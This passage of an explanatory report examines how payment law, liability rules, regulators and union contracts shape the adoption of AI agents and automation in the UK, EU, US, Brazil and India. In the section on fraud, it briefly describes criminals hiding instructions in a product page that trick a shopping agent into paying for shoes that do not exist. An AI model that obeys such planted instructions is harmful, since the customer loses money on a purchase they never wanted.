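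The position in the EU is similar. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) describes agent-initiated payments as allowed in principle under existing law, with no special regime. It recommends spending limits, lists of permitted payees and a rule that sends unusual payments back to the customer for sign-off while software handles the rest.

Mills describes a similar progression in the person's role, from an "approver", who authorises each action the AI has prepared, to an "observer", who sets limits and watches the results. This shift replaces sign-off on each action with something close to a one-time permission.

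### Who pays for the wrong shoes?

Pinsent Masons gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend £100 a month. The customer hasn't approved any particular purchase, so it is hard to say which purchases are unauthorised. Under UK and EU law, an authorised payment stands even if it was a mistake, but a bank must normally refund an unauthorised one promptly. An innocent customer loses at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, and normally loses nothing if the bank should have authenticated them and didn't.

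If the agent buys the wrong shoes for £80, the payment is within the budget and the customer probably authorised it. UK and EU customers can usually cancel an online order within 14 days, so they may lose only the return postage. If the agent goes over the budget and spends £150, the customer has a good argument that at least part of the spending was unauthorised. The bank would then have to refund that part and try to recover the money from whoever built the agent.

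Fraud is harder to deal with. A criminal can hide instructions in a product page that trick an agent into paying £90 for shoes that don't exist. The payment is within the budget, but the customer never wanted it. Freshfields suggests that regulators might copy the UK's rules for people who are tricked into making bank transfers. Under those rules, the sending bank refunds the victim up to £85,000, and the receiving bank covers half of the refund. If one in every thousand £80 payments by agents were fraudulent, refunds would cost the two banks an average of 8p per payment between them. A card issuer could afford that, but it would be harder to cover on ordinary transfers, because UK banks generally don't charge consumers for them.

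Pinsent Masons expects regulators to divide authorisation into two stages. They would ask first what the customer allowed the agent to do, and then whether each purchase stayed within those limits. The company that deployed the agent might be held responsible for purchases outside those limits.

American customers have less protection against an agent that overspends. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and a customer who saves a card with an agent arguably gives it apparent authority. Federal rules generally treat a debit card payment as authorised if the customer gave the card details to the person who made it, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Courts would have to decide how this rule applies when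 software, rather than a person, makes the payment. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if nobody reviews their actions. A shop could therefore try to hold the customer to the deal, and federal law gives online shoppers no general right to cancel because they have changed their minds.

An agent can therefore pay more easily in the US, but its owner may find it harder to get the money back.

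Uncertain liability can also lead banks to require approval when no law does. Mills expects a bank that can't tell who would bear a loss to protect itself by asking the customer to confirm every step. Abolishing strong customer authentication would not remove this reason for asking. A company can solve the problem without a new law by accepting the risk itself, as American Express did in April 2026 when it launched the first purchase protection from a card network for payments by agents.

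### Where the regulators stand

The FCA had previously maintained that its existing framework could cope with AI, but on 25 March 2026 it said it would consider whether agent-initiated payments required a change in regulation. Payment Expert called this the FCA's most concrete policy commitment on the technology so far, although the FCA committed only to considering a change. Pinsent Masons quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic".

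The Mills Review, which followed in July, recommended that the FCA consider defining what a valid instruction to an agent must contain, including its limits and how to cancel it. It also proposed requirements to link agents to verified identities, and clearer rules on liability. Mills preferred to develop these standards through open finance, the FCA's programme for sharing financial data between firms, but acknowledged that AI might spread faster than the programme matures. According to Payment Expert, the FCA aims to have a framework for the first open finance scheme by the end of 2027.

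Also in July, HM Treasury opened a consultation on payment law, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). It repeated a commitment to start revoking the authentication rules in the 2017 regulations so that the FCA can replace them with rules about outcomes. An earlier government review had found that the technical standards reduced fraud but made paying a nuisance. The Treasury also asked whether the law's concepts of consent, authentication and liability still work for AI agents, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The consultation closed on 6 October, Linklaters reports.

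That month the banks' trade body, UK Finance, asked for clearer rules on digital verification, as Lu-Hai Liang reported in *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* (2026). The FCA then announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, the authority customers give them, accountability and the execution of payments. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) traces the plan to a speech by the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026).

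In late November the FCA published its guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that banks and payment companies should consider whether to accept payments from an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on. They must also work out how to recognise an agent and establish what its owner has allowed. Technology companies may need the FCA's authorisation if their agents provide payment services, whatever they call their business. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and has given examples of good and poor practice.

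The FCA hasn't forbidden agents to make payments, but it also hasn't told banks that a token with limits is enough to authorise one. A cautious bank can follow the guidance and still ask for a fingerprint for every payment.

### Would agents abandon cards to save the fee?

In Citrini's scenario, agents look for ways to save their users money, and the obvious target is the "2-3% card interchange rate", as Stocktwits quotes it. By 2027 most agents have switched to stablecoins, which settle almost instantly for a fraction of a penny.

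The interchange fee is only the part of the cost that the merchant's bank pays to the cardholder's bank, so 2 to 3 per cent is closer to the whole cost of accepting an American credit card. The EU and the UK cap interchange at 0.3 per cent for consumer credit cards and 0.2 per cent for debit cards. In the US, the Federal Reserve's 2011 rule capped the fee on a $100 purchase at about 27 cents for debit cards from large banks. Citrini's argument therefore applies mainly to American credit cards.

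Suppose an American buys shoes for $100 and the shop pays $2.50 in card fees. The shop pays the fee, but the customer gets much of what it buys. With some plausible assumptions, those benefits are worth about $2.20:

| Benefit to the customer | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1.5 per cent back | $1.50 |
| Credit until the bill is due | One month at 5 per cent a year | $0.40 |
| Disputes | One purchase in 500 fails and the bank recovers the money | $0.20 |
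| Fraud cover | Fraud equal to 0.1 per cent of spending | $0.10 |

If the shop charges $100 either way, a user whose agent pays in stablecoins loses $2.20 in benefits and saves nothing. The agent should switch only if the shop offers a discount of more than $2.20. The shop saves $2.50 from the switch, so after the discount it has less than 30 cents left to cover the costs of the stablecoin payment and make the switch worthwhile.

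A transfer from one stablecoin wallet to another might cost less than a cent. But most people keep their money in a bank, and most shops pay suppliers from a bank account, so somebody has to convert dollars into stablecoins and back. When the payments company Stripe launched stablecoin payments for merchants in 2024, it charged 1.5 per cent. At that price, the switch would leave the shop and the customer $1.20 worse off.

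The result depends heavily on the rewards. Without them, the customer's benefits are worth 70 cents, and the switch saves $1.80 before conversion costs, or 30 cents after Stripe's 1.5 per cent fee. Agents would also notice small discounts that people ignore, which is a good argument for Citrini's scenario, but they can notice 1.5 per cent in card rewards as well as a 2 per cent discount. In an example from Freshfields, the user asks an agent to "pay using the most rewarding card in my wallet".

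Citrini's case is much stronger for tiny payments between machines. Small American merchants commonly pay 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents per card payment, so accepting 10 cents by card costs them three times as much as the payment. The buyer doesn't need rewards or a month's credit on 10 cents either. An agent that buys data 1,000 times a day would have good reason to use stablecoins, but card companies would lose little if these payments moved to stablecoins, because they earn little from them today.

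Stablecoins may not bypass the card networks. Deloitte, a consultancy, expects early retail use in the US to run largely through debit and credit cards issued on the big networks. A shop that accepts such a card still pays a card fee. Deloitte thinks broader use of stablecoins could reach a tipping point around 2028, possibly because of shopping by AI agents.

The law might give agents another reason to choose stablecoins. The Treasury confirms that UK payment regulation does not yet cover stablecoin payments, so neither the authentication rule nor the refund rules that protect customers apply to them. The government intends to bring payments in certain UK-issued stablecoins under the payment rules, which would make them safer and give agents less scope to pay without the customer's approval.

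### How many agents are paying?

The largest published figure comes from China, where Alipay's system for agent payments served 100 million users and processed 120 million transactions in one week of February 2026, according to a footnote in Mills. That is about 200 transactions a second, far too many for a pilot, but only 1.2 per user, which looks more like people trying a new feature than routinely letting an agent do their shopping. Alipay could build the system without first agreeing a standard with rival card networks because it runs its own wallet and works directly with a vast number of merchants.

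Figures for Western countries are much weaker. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, a 2026 survey of 100 finance and risk managers at UK online retailers, found that 58 per cent believed agents had already bought from their sites, but only 27 per cent were sure. Shops have no standard way to tell. According to the same report, none of the new card-network systems or online payment protocols had produced a meaningful volume of agent payments in the UK. Some agents may have been paying with ordinary saved cards, and a shop could easily mistake those purchases for a person's. Hardly any agents were using stablecoins when Bloomberg looked in March.

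In the same survey, 39 per cent of retailers said uncertainty about which technical standard to adopt was holding them back, the most common answer. Lack of regulatory guidance came next at 34 per cent, followed by lack of money or staff and uncertainty about how agents would find the shop, both at 33 per cent, and an unclear business case at 31 per cent. With 100 respondents, the order means little, but the law was clearly only one of several obstacles.

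All four global card networks have launched systems for AI agents, and Google, OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase have their own protocols. Mills warns that many of these don't work together and that customers can't cancel an agent's permission in the same way everywhere. Solicitors Journal reports that some online platforms have also restricted agents. Companies could resolve all of these problems without a change in the law.

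If strong customer authentication were the main obstacle, agents should have been making many more payments in the US, which doesn't require it, than in the UK, which does. Yet the Payments Association reports live use of the new systems in Latin America, South-East Asia and parts of Europe, where the authentication rule applies, and does not mention the US. This is rough evidence, because the association gives no volumes and American customers differ from Europeans in other ways. But it suggests that the rule hasn't determined where agents start making payments. The rule could matter more once the standards work and customers want to use them.

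Many customers may want to keep approving their purchases anyway. In a 2025 survey by the payments company Worldpay, which the association cites, 31 per cent of UK shoppers said they would let an agent shop for them, and 68 per cent wanted full control over what it bought. Across the seven countries surveyed, respondents were most willing to delegate routine purchases under $100, such as cinema tickets and meal deliveries. Few would let an agent make purchases above $1,000.

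## How long it takes to change payment laws and networks

Customers in the EU and the UK who want an AI agent to pay without asking them may have to wait for a new law, which can take years. In 2013, the European Commission proposed the authentication rule that now hinders such payments, and the UK began enforcing it for online shopping in 2022.

### Four laws and their dates

Four dates matter for a payment law: when it is proposed, when a legislature adopts it, when it starts to apply, and when regulators start enforcing it. Enforcement can begin years after the law starts to apply.

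The authentication rule comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2. The Commission proposed it on 24 July 2013, and the EU adopted it on 25 November 2015. The directive left the technical details of authentication to the European Banking Authority, and the final standards came out only in March 2018. Firms then had 18 months to prepare before the rule took effect on 14 September 2019.

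Because many banks and shops still weren't ready to authenticate online card payments, the European Banking Authority let national regulators delay enforcement until the end of 2020. The UK's FCA first gave firms until March 2021, then added six months because of the pandemic and another six to avoid disrupting shops. UK enforcement began on 14 March 2022.

The rule took 104 months to go from proposal to implementation. Politicians and officials took 56 months to settle it, and firms took another 48 to implement it, 30 more than planned.

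The EU is now replacing PSD2. On 28 June 2023 the Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state, and a third directive, PSD3, which each country must write into its own law. Together they will also replace the EU's directive on electronic money (PwC Legal, *The PSR and PSD3 move forward*, 2026). Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, and the Council published the final compromise texts on 23 April 2026 (William Fry, *PSD3/PSR*). The Council adopted its formal position six months later, on 29 October, by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026).

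Parliament then still had to hold its second reading. The chair of its economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without changes, so Parliament will almost certainly approve it. But European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) does not mention the package in its account of the late-November session, and the two laws were apparently still awaiting the second reading in early December.

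In April, Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) forecast that the EU would adopt its new payment rules that spring and that they would apply from the first half of 2028. The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication and applies 21 months later. If the EU publishes it in mid-January 2027, firms will have to comply from about November 2028. By then, the Commission's draft will be more than five years old. The Commission published that draft nearly two years before Visa and Mastercard announced their first systems for payments by AI agents, although negotiators could change it until late 2025.

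The EU moved faster on instant payments, bank transfers that arrive within ten seconds at any hour. The Commission proposed a regulation on 26 October 2022, and the EU adopted it on 13 March 2024. Euro-area banks had to be able to receive instant payments from 9 January 2025 and send them from 9 October 2025. Banks in other EU countries and some non-bank payment companies have longer. *Payments in 2027* (Ines, 2026) lists the remaining deadlines as 9 January, 9 April and 9 July 2027.

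This happened quickly partly because European banks had already built the system. They launched a common instant-payment scheme in November 2017, but joining was voluntary, and at the start of 2022 only 11 per cent of euro transfers were instant. The regulation mostly had to make the remaining banks use a system that already worked.

The US Congress took only five months to pass a stablecoin law. Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the first version on 4 February 2025, and President Trump signed the final one on 18 July. The *GENIUS Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires issuers to hold at least a dollar of safe, liquid assets for every dollar of stablecoins, and lets only approved issuers operate in the US. It left most of the details to regulators and gave them a year to write the rules.

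Federal regulators missed the GENIUS Act's deadline for stablecoin rules, according to The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a 376-page proposal in February 2026, received hundreds of comments, and issued its final rule in October, three months late. The Federal Reserve only proposed its own rules on 24 September, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*. Banks have since asked the Fed to let several of them share one stablecoin issuer, which could put three federal regulators in charge of a single venture, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Ask the Fed to Let Them Share a Stablecoin Issuer* (2026).

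The GENIUS Act takes effect 18 months after signing or 120 days after regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first. If regulators had issued final rules on the day of their deadline, the law would have taken effect in mid-November 2026. It will instead take effect on 18 January 2027, about nine weeks later. In October the OCC had still not announced when it would accept applications from companies that want to issue stablecoins, according to *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026). Rules against money laundering were also still to come. Crypto exchanges and similar firms must stop selling stablecoins from unapproved issuers by 18 July 2028.

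The intervals in the table are in months and are rounded, so some rows do not add up exactly. For the stablecoin law, the third interval runs to the 2028 ban on sales.

| Law | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to application | Application to enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication rule, online card payments in the EU | 28 | 46 | 16 | 89 |
| Authentication rule, online card payments in the UK | 28 | 46 | 30 | 104 |
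| Instant payments, euro-area banks | 17 | 19 | No general delay | 35 |
| Instant payments, banks in other EU countries | 17 | 40 | Still to come | 56 |
| Payment Services Regulation | 41 so far | About 22 | Unknown | At least 63 |
| US stablecoin law | 5 | 18 | 18 | 41 |

In Citrini's scenario, agents are moving payments off the card networks by early 2027, a year after Citrini published the scenario. None of these laws went from proposal to full effect in less than about three years.

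Even these totals are too low to forecast how long the next law will take. They start when a proposal is published, which may come after years of debate. The US Treasury and other regulators asked Congress for a stablecoin law in November 2021, and several bills failed before one passed. The law was signed 44 months after that request, compared with the five months counted in the table. The table also leaves out bills that never pass. In July 2025 the House of Representatives approved the Clarity Act, a broader law on digital assets, the day before Trump signed the stablecoin law. Thirteen months later, The Block wrote that the Clarity Act was unlikely to pass in 2026.

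Payments can change before the law does. Companies had been issuing stablecoins since 2014, and about $250 billion worth were in circulation when Trump signed the GENIUS Act in July 2025. The lack of a law mainly held back banks, which wanted clear permission first.

The authentication rule is an even more unusual case because it added an approval requirement. While Britain delayed enforcing it, customers could keep paying many shops without an identity check. If frightened voters demand new restrictions on AI, as Flight predicts, legislators will face the same delays as people trying to remove old ones.

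A legislature can also limit how long an approval takes. Under the stablecoin law, a foreign issuer's registration counts as approved after 30 days unless the OCC rejects it, so a backlog can't hold it up. But the Treasury must first decide that the issuer's home country has comparable rules, which can take up to 210 days.

### Banks and shops that wait for each other

Firms needed 48 months to introduce authentication partly because no firm could do it alone. The bank had to be able to check the customer, the shop's payment provider to request the check, and the network to carry the messages between them. A shop that was ready early gained little until the banks were ready too.

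The American move to chip cards shows the same problem with no legislature involved. Criminals can easily copy the magnetic stripe on a card, but can't easily copy a chip. A chip protects a payment only if the card has one and the shop's terminal can read it. If a share c of cards have chips and a share m of terminals can read them, and the two are unrelated, the share of payments protected is

$$c\times m$$

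When 30 per cent of cards and 30 per cent of terminals are ready, chips protect only 9 per cent of payments. By then, both sides have paid for nearly a third of the upgrade, so each side saves money by letting the other go first.

In August 2011 Visa announced a change that would give shops a financial reason to install chip terminals. From 1 October 2015, if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card in a shop that couldn't read chips, the shop's side would normally bear the loss instead of the bank that issued the card. Petrol stations got longer because their pumps cost more to replace. Suppose a shop takes $500,000 a year by card and counterfeits account for 0.05 per cent of it. Before the change, the shop lost nothing from this fraud. Afterwards, once its customers had chip cards, it stood to lose $250 a year, so avoiding that loss would cover the cost of a $500 terminal in two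 years.

Visa counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015, a month before the deadline. By December 2018 it counted 3.1 million, or 68 per cent of the total. If the total stayed about the same, only around 9 per cent were ready by the deadline, despite four years' notice. Most of the others started accepting chip cards only once the delay was costing them money, and nearly a third of all locations still didn't accept them more than three years after the deadline.

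Some shops were slow to accept chip cards because they had to wait for testing. The card networks required each shop's payment system to pass tests before the shop could switch on a new chip terminal, and in 2015 and 2016 many shops waited months for their turn. The networks are private companies, but their requirement created a queue much like a regulator's. Visa simplified its tests in June 2016.

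FedNow, the Federal Reserve's system for instant transfers between American banks, is a better test than chip cards of how fast a digital process can change, because it needs no new equipment in shops. The Federal Reserve announced it in August 2019 and opened it in July 2023 with 35 banks and credit unions. Joining is voluntary. Two years after the launch, about 1,400 of the country's roughly 9,000 banks and credit unions had joined, many of them only to receive payments. FedNow carried about 1.5 million payments in 2024.

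The formula for chip cards also applies here, because a transfer works only if both banks have joined. If member banks held 40 per cent of all accounts, a transfer between two randomly chosen accounts would work 16 per cent of the time. A bank can't sensibly advertise a service that usually fails, so customers don't hear about it and other banks see no demand.

### When a central bank makes the banks join

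Brazil avoided this problem by making large banks join. Its central bank published the basic requirements for an instant payment system in December 2018 and launched the system, Pix, in November 2020. Banks and payment companies with more than 500,000 customer accounts had to take part from the start. If institutions holding 90 per cent of accounts take part, 81 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of account holders can pay each other on the first day. Payments are free for individuals. Every app had to offer Pix in much the same way, so a customer scans a standard QR code or types in the payee's phone number, whichever bank the payee uses.

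India's payment system, UPI, began in 2016. The National Payments Corporation of India, a bank-owned company that the central bank helped set up, wrote a common standard that lets any participating app move money between accounts at different banks. India relied less on compulsion at the start, though the central bank pushed banks to take part. Since 2020, shops have paid no fee on ordinary UPI payments.

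The numbers of payments, in billions, grew as follows:

| | UPI, year to March | Pix, calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.02 | |
| 2018 | 0.9 | |
| 2019 | 5 | |
| 2020 | 13 | |
| 2021 | 22 | 9 |
| 2022 | 46 | 24 |
| 2023 | 84 | 42 |
| 2024 | 131 | 64 |
| 2025 | 186 | 80 |

The Federal Reserve took nearly four years to build FedNow, its instant payment system, while Brazil built Pix in less than two. In 2024, Pix handled as many payments about every 12 minutes as FedNow did all year.

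Pix caught on faster than UPI as well. Brazilians made about 44 Pix payments per person in its first full year, a level India didn't pass until UPI's seventh year. That fits the idea that compulsion speeds up adoption, but conditions in the two countries were very different at launch. When UPI launched in 2016, many Indians had no smartphone. Brazil launched Pix during the pandemic, when people were avoiding cash and the government had just paid emergency aid into tens of millions of digital accounts.

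India also had a shock in November 2016, when the government withdrew banknotes that made up 86 per cent of the value of cash in circulation. More than 99 per cent of the growth in the table came after March 2018, so the withdrawal can't be the main reason for UPI's success, though it is a popular explanation.

The comparison with the US is also imperfect, because Americans already had other ways to send money quickly and credit cards that pay them rewards. In *A2A payments* (2026), Francesco Burelli of the consultancy Arkwright compares bank-to-bank payments in the EU, the UK, Brazil, India and the US. Burelli finds that they developed differently on similar technology, and attributes this mainly to policy, costs, existing payment methods and how each country settles disputes. Compulsion therefore can't explain all of the difference, but it is hard to see how Pix could have reached nearly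 every Brazilian bank customer in its first year without it.

This is the best evidence that regulators can speed change up as well as slow it down. When each company is waiting for the others, a regulator can save years by setting a deadline and enforcing it for everyone. The EU's instant payments law did something similar, after more than four years of voluntary membership had given instant payments an 11 per cent share.

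The same power lets a regulator keep a company out. WhatsApp launched payments in Brazil on 15 June 2020, five months before Pix. Eight days later the central bank had the service suspended, saying it needed to assess the effect on competition. WhatsApp got permission in March 2021, when Pix had been running for four months. In India, WhatsApp began testing UPI payments in February 2018. The National Payments Corporation let it launch in November 2020, but with at most 20 million users at first, and removed the last limit only at the end of 2024. Although its software worked, WhatsApp had to wait almost seven years to offer payments to all of its hundreds of millions of Indian users.

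AI agents may benefit from India's arrangement, in which one organisation can change the payment standard for the whole country. In October 2025 that organisation, the National Payments Corporation, announced a pilot with OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay that lets people buy things through ChatGPT and pay by UPI, including with money they have set aside in advance. The pilot is a long way from routine use, but European negotiators were then still finishing a text that will probably not apply until late 2028.

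### Shops that must take cash

Some American states and cities preserve an old way of paying by requiring private shops to accept cash, which no federal law does. Massachusetts has had such a law since 1978. New Jersey and Philadelphia passed similar laws in 2019, and New York City's took effect in November 2020, with fines of up to $1,000 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Supporters mainly wanted to protect people who can't easily pay any other way. About 4 per cent of American households had no bank account in 2023.

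These laws hardly slow the spread of new payment methods, because shops that take cash can also take other forms of payment. Massachusetts has had its law for nearly half a century, and its residents use cards like other Americans. Federal Reserve surveys found that cash fell from 31 per cent of US consumers' payments in 2016 to 14 per cent in 2024, while more cities and states were requiring shops to accept it. The laws also generally exempt online purchases, which are the kind AI agents make.

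Laws that require shops to accept cash stop them from saving the whole cost of handling it. With 14 per cent of payments in cash, a shop still needs a till, change and someone to take the money to the bank. This was awkward for Amazon's Go shops, which had no checkouts and used cameras and sensors to charge customers as they walked out. After Philadelphia and New Jersey passed their laws, Amazon began accepting cash in 2019 by having an employee scan the goods and take the money.

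New York's law allows a cheaper solution. A shop may refuse cash if it has a machine that turns banknotes into a prepaid card without charging a fee, so even a shop with no staff can comply.

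## Union agreements and works councils

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers that fixes pay and working conditions for a set term. Unlike a payment law, it binds only those who sign it, and both sides know the day it runs out. Many agreements also limit what an employer may do with new technology, and they use four kinds of clause:

- A ban keeps a particular technology out until the contract ends.
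- A notice or consent clause makes the employer tell the union about a new system before using it, and then either bargain over it or get the union's agreement.
- A job guarantee lets the machine in, but the employer has to keep the people it replaces.
- A gain-sharing clause lets the machine in and gives workers some of the money it saves.

A job guarantee can slow automation even if it doesn't ban new machines, because it delays the savings that would justify buying them. Suppose a machine could replace 100 workers who cost $100,000 a year each. An employer free to dismiss them all would save $10 million a year. If it has to keep them, and 5 per cent of those remaining leave each year, its annual savings are only $0.5 million after one year and about $4 million after ten.

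A union that thinks an employer has broken the contract files a grievance. If the two sides can't settle it, an arbitrator decides. American contracts usually forbid strikes during their term, so the threat of a strike matters most when a contract is about to expire.

A union's threat to strike becomes less effective at blocking automation as machines improve. Suppose automation would save a port $10 million a year and a strike would cost it $5 million a day. A six-year ban on automation would cost the port $60 million, so it should accept the ban if the alternative is a strike of more than 12 days. If better machines double the savings, the union must be able to strike for more than 24 days to win the same ban.

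### The dockworkers' contract

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, went on strike for three days over pay and automation. Nearly 99 per cent of voting members approved the resulting contract, which covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. It runs until 30 September 2030 and raises top pay in steps from $39 to $63 an hour.

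The *Master Contract* of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), an employers' group, bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, meaning those "devoid of human interaction", for its whole term. It also bans remote operation of the big cranes that lift containers off ships.

For other technology, the employers won something. The previous contract, which Fortune (2024) quotes, allowed no semi-automated equipment "until both parties agree to workforce protections and staffing levels". The union could simply never agree. The new contract gives the employer a way through:

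1. The employer notifies the union in writing, and the two sides have 120 days to negotiate at the port.
2. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle what remains.
3. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days.
4. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the arbitration, and the ruling is binding.

That comes to 210 days plus the hearing, or a little over seven months, unless both sides agree to extend it. An employer must also finish the procedure before buying the equipment, so it can't have a crane built in the meantime. Minor technology that doesn't affect jobs or hours can skip the procedure if the committee's two chairmen agree, and they have 15 days to answer.

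The old veto was less absolute in practice than its wording suggests. People familiar with the negotiations told gCaptain that the union's president, Harold Daggett, was trying to stop technology that he and his committee had previously approved.

The staffing rules may discourage automation more than the seven months do. Terminals use large cranes to stack containers in the yard, and semi-automated ones can do much of the stacking themselves. Under the new contract, each newly deployed yard crane needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. If a terminal has 20 such cranes and one person could supervise five, it needs four operators but must employ 20. The cranes may still be worth buying, because they pack containers more tightly and land at a port is scarce.

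The ports' union contract requires employers to identify the new work a technology creates and settle staffing with the union, but it doesn't set a number of new jobs. It is vaguer than a source's statement to Fortune (2025) that ports would have to hire new workers when they brought in new technology.

Dockworkers also get a share of the gains from shipping containers, a much older technology. Employers have paid a "container royalty" since 1960, because containers that other workers pack inland leave less work on the docks. Two of the royalties, at $1 a ton each, go towards cash payments to dockworkers, so a container holding ten tons of goods brings them $20 before expenses. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the new deal increases the payouts. A charge like this delays a machine only if the machine is barely worth buying.

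An employer that breaks the technology rules pays $10,000 a day. That adds up to $3.65 million a year, about what 32 dockworkers earn at the current top rate of $54 an hour without overtime. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may stop work despite the no-strike clause.

These rules bind only the companies that signed. In April 2025, a month after the signing, dockworkers in Norfolk, Virginia, found semi-automated cranes going up without the required notice, according to a union complaint described in WHRO's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia, CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025). The state port authority had bought the cranes. Virginia doesn't let state agencies bargain with unions, so the authority had set up a separate company to run the terminals, and the contract bound only that company. The company said it couldn't comply because it hadn't made the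 purchases.

The union sued the authority, but a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026, months after the cranes went up. The dismissal was mainly on technical grounds, and the union may file the case again, according to Chirls in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*.

Daggett doesn't seem to expect the contract to prevent automation for long. In ILA's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026), he urges members to move more containers per hour because "automation is around the corner", and says that no contract in the history of maritime labour has cost employers more. But replacing a dockworker on $63 an hour saves 62 per cent more than replacing one on $39, so the pay rise makes automation more attractive once the ban expires.

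Daggett has also called for dockworkers everywhere to strike against companies that automate any port in the world, according to Spencer (2025), who writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. His own members have promised not to strike before October 2030, with a few exceptions, but they may refuse to cross a genuine picket line, so they could still give such a strike some support.

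### Writers and actors

Hollywood's writers won their first limits on AI in 2023, after a 148-day strike, according to DLA Piper (2023). Studios cannot require a writer to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they provide is AI-generated. They also cannot treat AI-generated text as a writer's work when they decide pay and credit. A studio may still use a model to draft a script, but if it then hires someone to turn the draft into a screenplay, it can't pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, which removes much of the saving.

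The writers' next contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual. It keeps the 2023 protections and adds one duty, set out in the Writers Guild of America (WGA) memorandum (2026). A studio must notify the union if it sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial, public AI system on writers' scripts. The union may then ask for a meeting, which can cover payment for the writers.

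This clause is weak because the studio doesn't need consent or have to pay the writers anything, and the duty doesn't cover a studio that trains its own model. The union also had to prioritize its health fund, which was in trouble, and this left it less bargaining power to use on AI. The WGA expects the deal to bring the fund at least $321 million extra, including $280 million in new money from the companies.

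Neither side can force the other to renegotiate early. The window for giving notice of new talks is 60 to 90 days before the contract expires, from 31 January to 2 March 2030. If a model becomes able to write excellent screenplays in 2027, writers and studios will still be bound by the existing clauses.

The actors' 2023 contract, which followed a strike, expired on 30 June 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that members approved its successor by more than 91 per cent. The new contract runs until 30 June 2030.

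The main dispute was over "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real people but aren't copies of any identifiable actor. The old contract required studios to notify the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and bargain before using one. Studios now also say they don't intend to give a synthetic a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the studio has to show this value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor.

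TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* notes that nobody has defined "significant additional value". An arbitrator may have to decide whether a smaller budget counts. The contract has been in force for only five months, so there has been little time for a test case.

The new rule on damages may matter more than the wording. The new contract says damages won't necessarily be limited to what a human actor would have earned. With that limit, a studio could break the contract over a $20,000 role and lose nothing, because an arbitrator could award no more than the $20,000 it would have paid the actor.

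The 2023 contract let studios use an actor's digital replica to dub a performance into another language without the actor's consent. Studios will need that consent for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027. This is a small example of what Flight predicted for whole countries, where improvements in the technology would lead to new approval requirements.

Another clause protects the union's ability to strike. During a strike, studios may not use an actor's replica for anything that needs consent and that the actor could refuse to do in person. Without some such rule, a studio that could finish its films with digital replicas would have little to fear from a strike, and the union could lose leverage to negotiate limits on AI.

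The writers', actors' and dockworkers' contracts all expire between May and September 2030. Citrini's crisis scenario takes place entirely in 2027 and 2028, when all three will still be in force.

### Sixty days in a newsroom

Office contracts tend to require much less. The news company Politico has agreed with its journalists' union to give 60 days' notice of technology that would materially change their jobs, and to bargain over it. If Politico uses AI in newsgathering, a person has to oversee it. The notice duty applies to each new tool for as long as the contract lasts. US labour law generally keeps such terms in force after a contract expires, while the two sides negotiate the next one.

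Politico published live AI-generated summaries of the Democratic convention in August 2024 and of the vice-presidential debate that October. In 2025 it offered subscribers an AI tool that wrote policy reports from its journalism. Politico's union filed a grievance, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken their contract by skipping the required notice and human oversight.

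The ruling came about 15 months after the first summaries. Obeying the clause would have delayed them by two months. An employer that expects slow arbitration and a mild penalty may go ahead without complying and argue the case later. Readers will also have lost interest in a convention long before anyone rules on how it was covered.

Dockworkers can get a ruling much sooner under USMX's contract, which lets the head of either side request expedited arbitration once both heads have considered the matter. The arbitrator must then convene a hearing within 24 hours, at the terminal if necessary, and normally rules at the end of it. A union negotiating an AI clause might do well to give this timetable priority over the ban when deciding what to copy.

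### What a German works council can stop

German unions negotiate pay mostly for whole industries. In workplaces with at least five permanent employees, staff can also elect a works council. Its rights are set by law and don't expire with a contract, but it may not call a strike.

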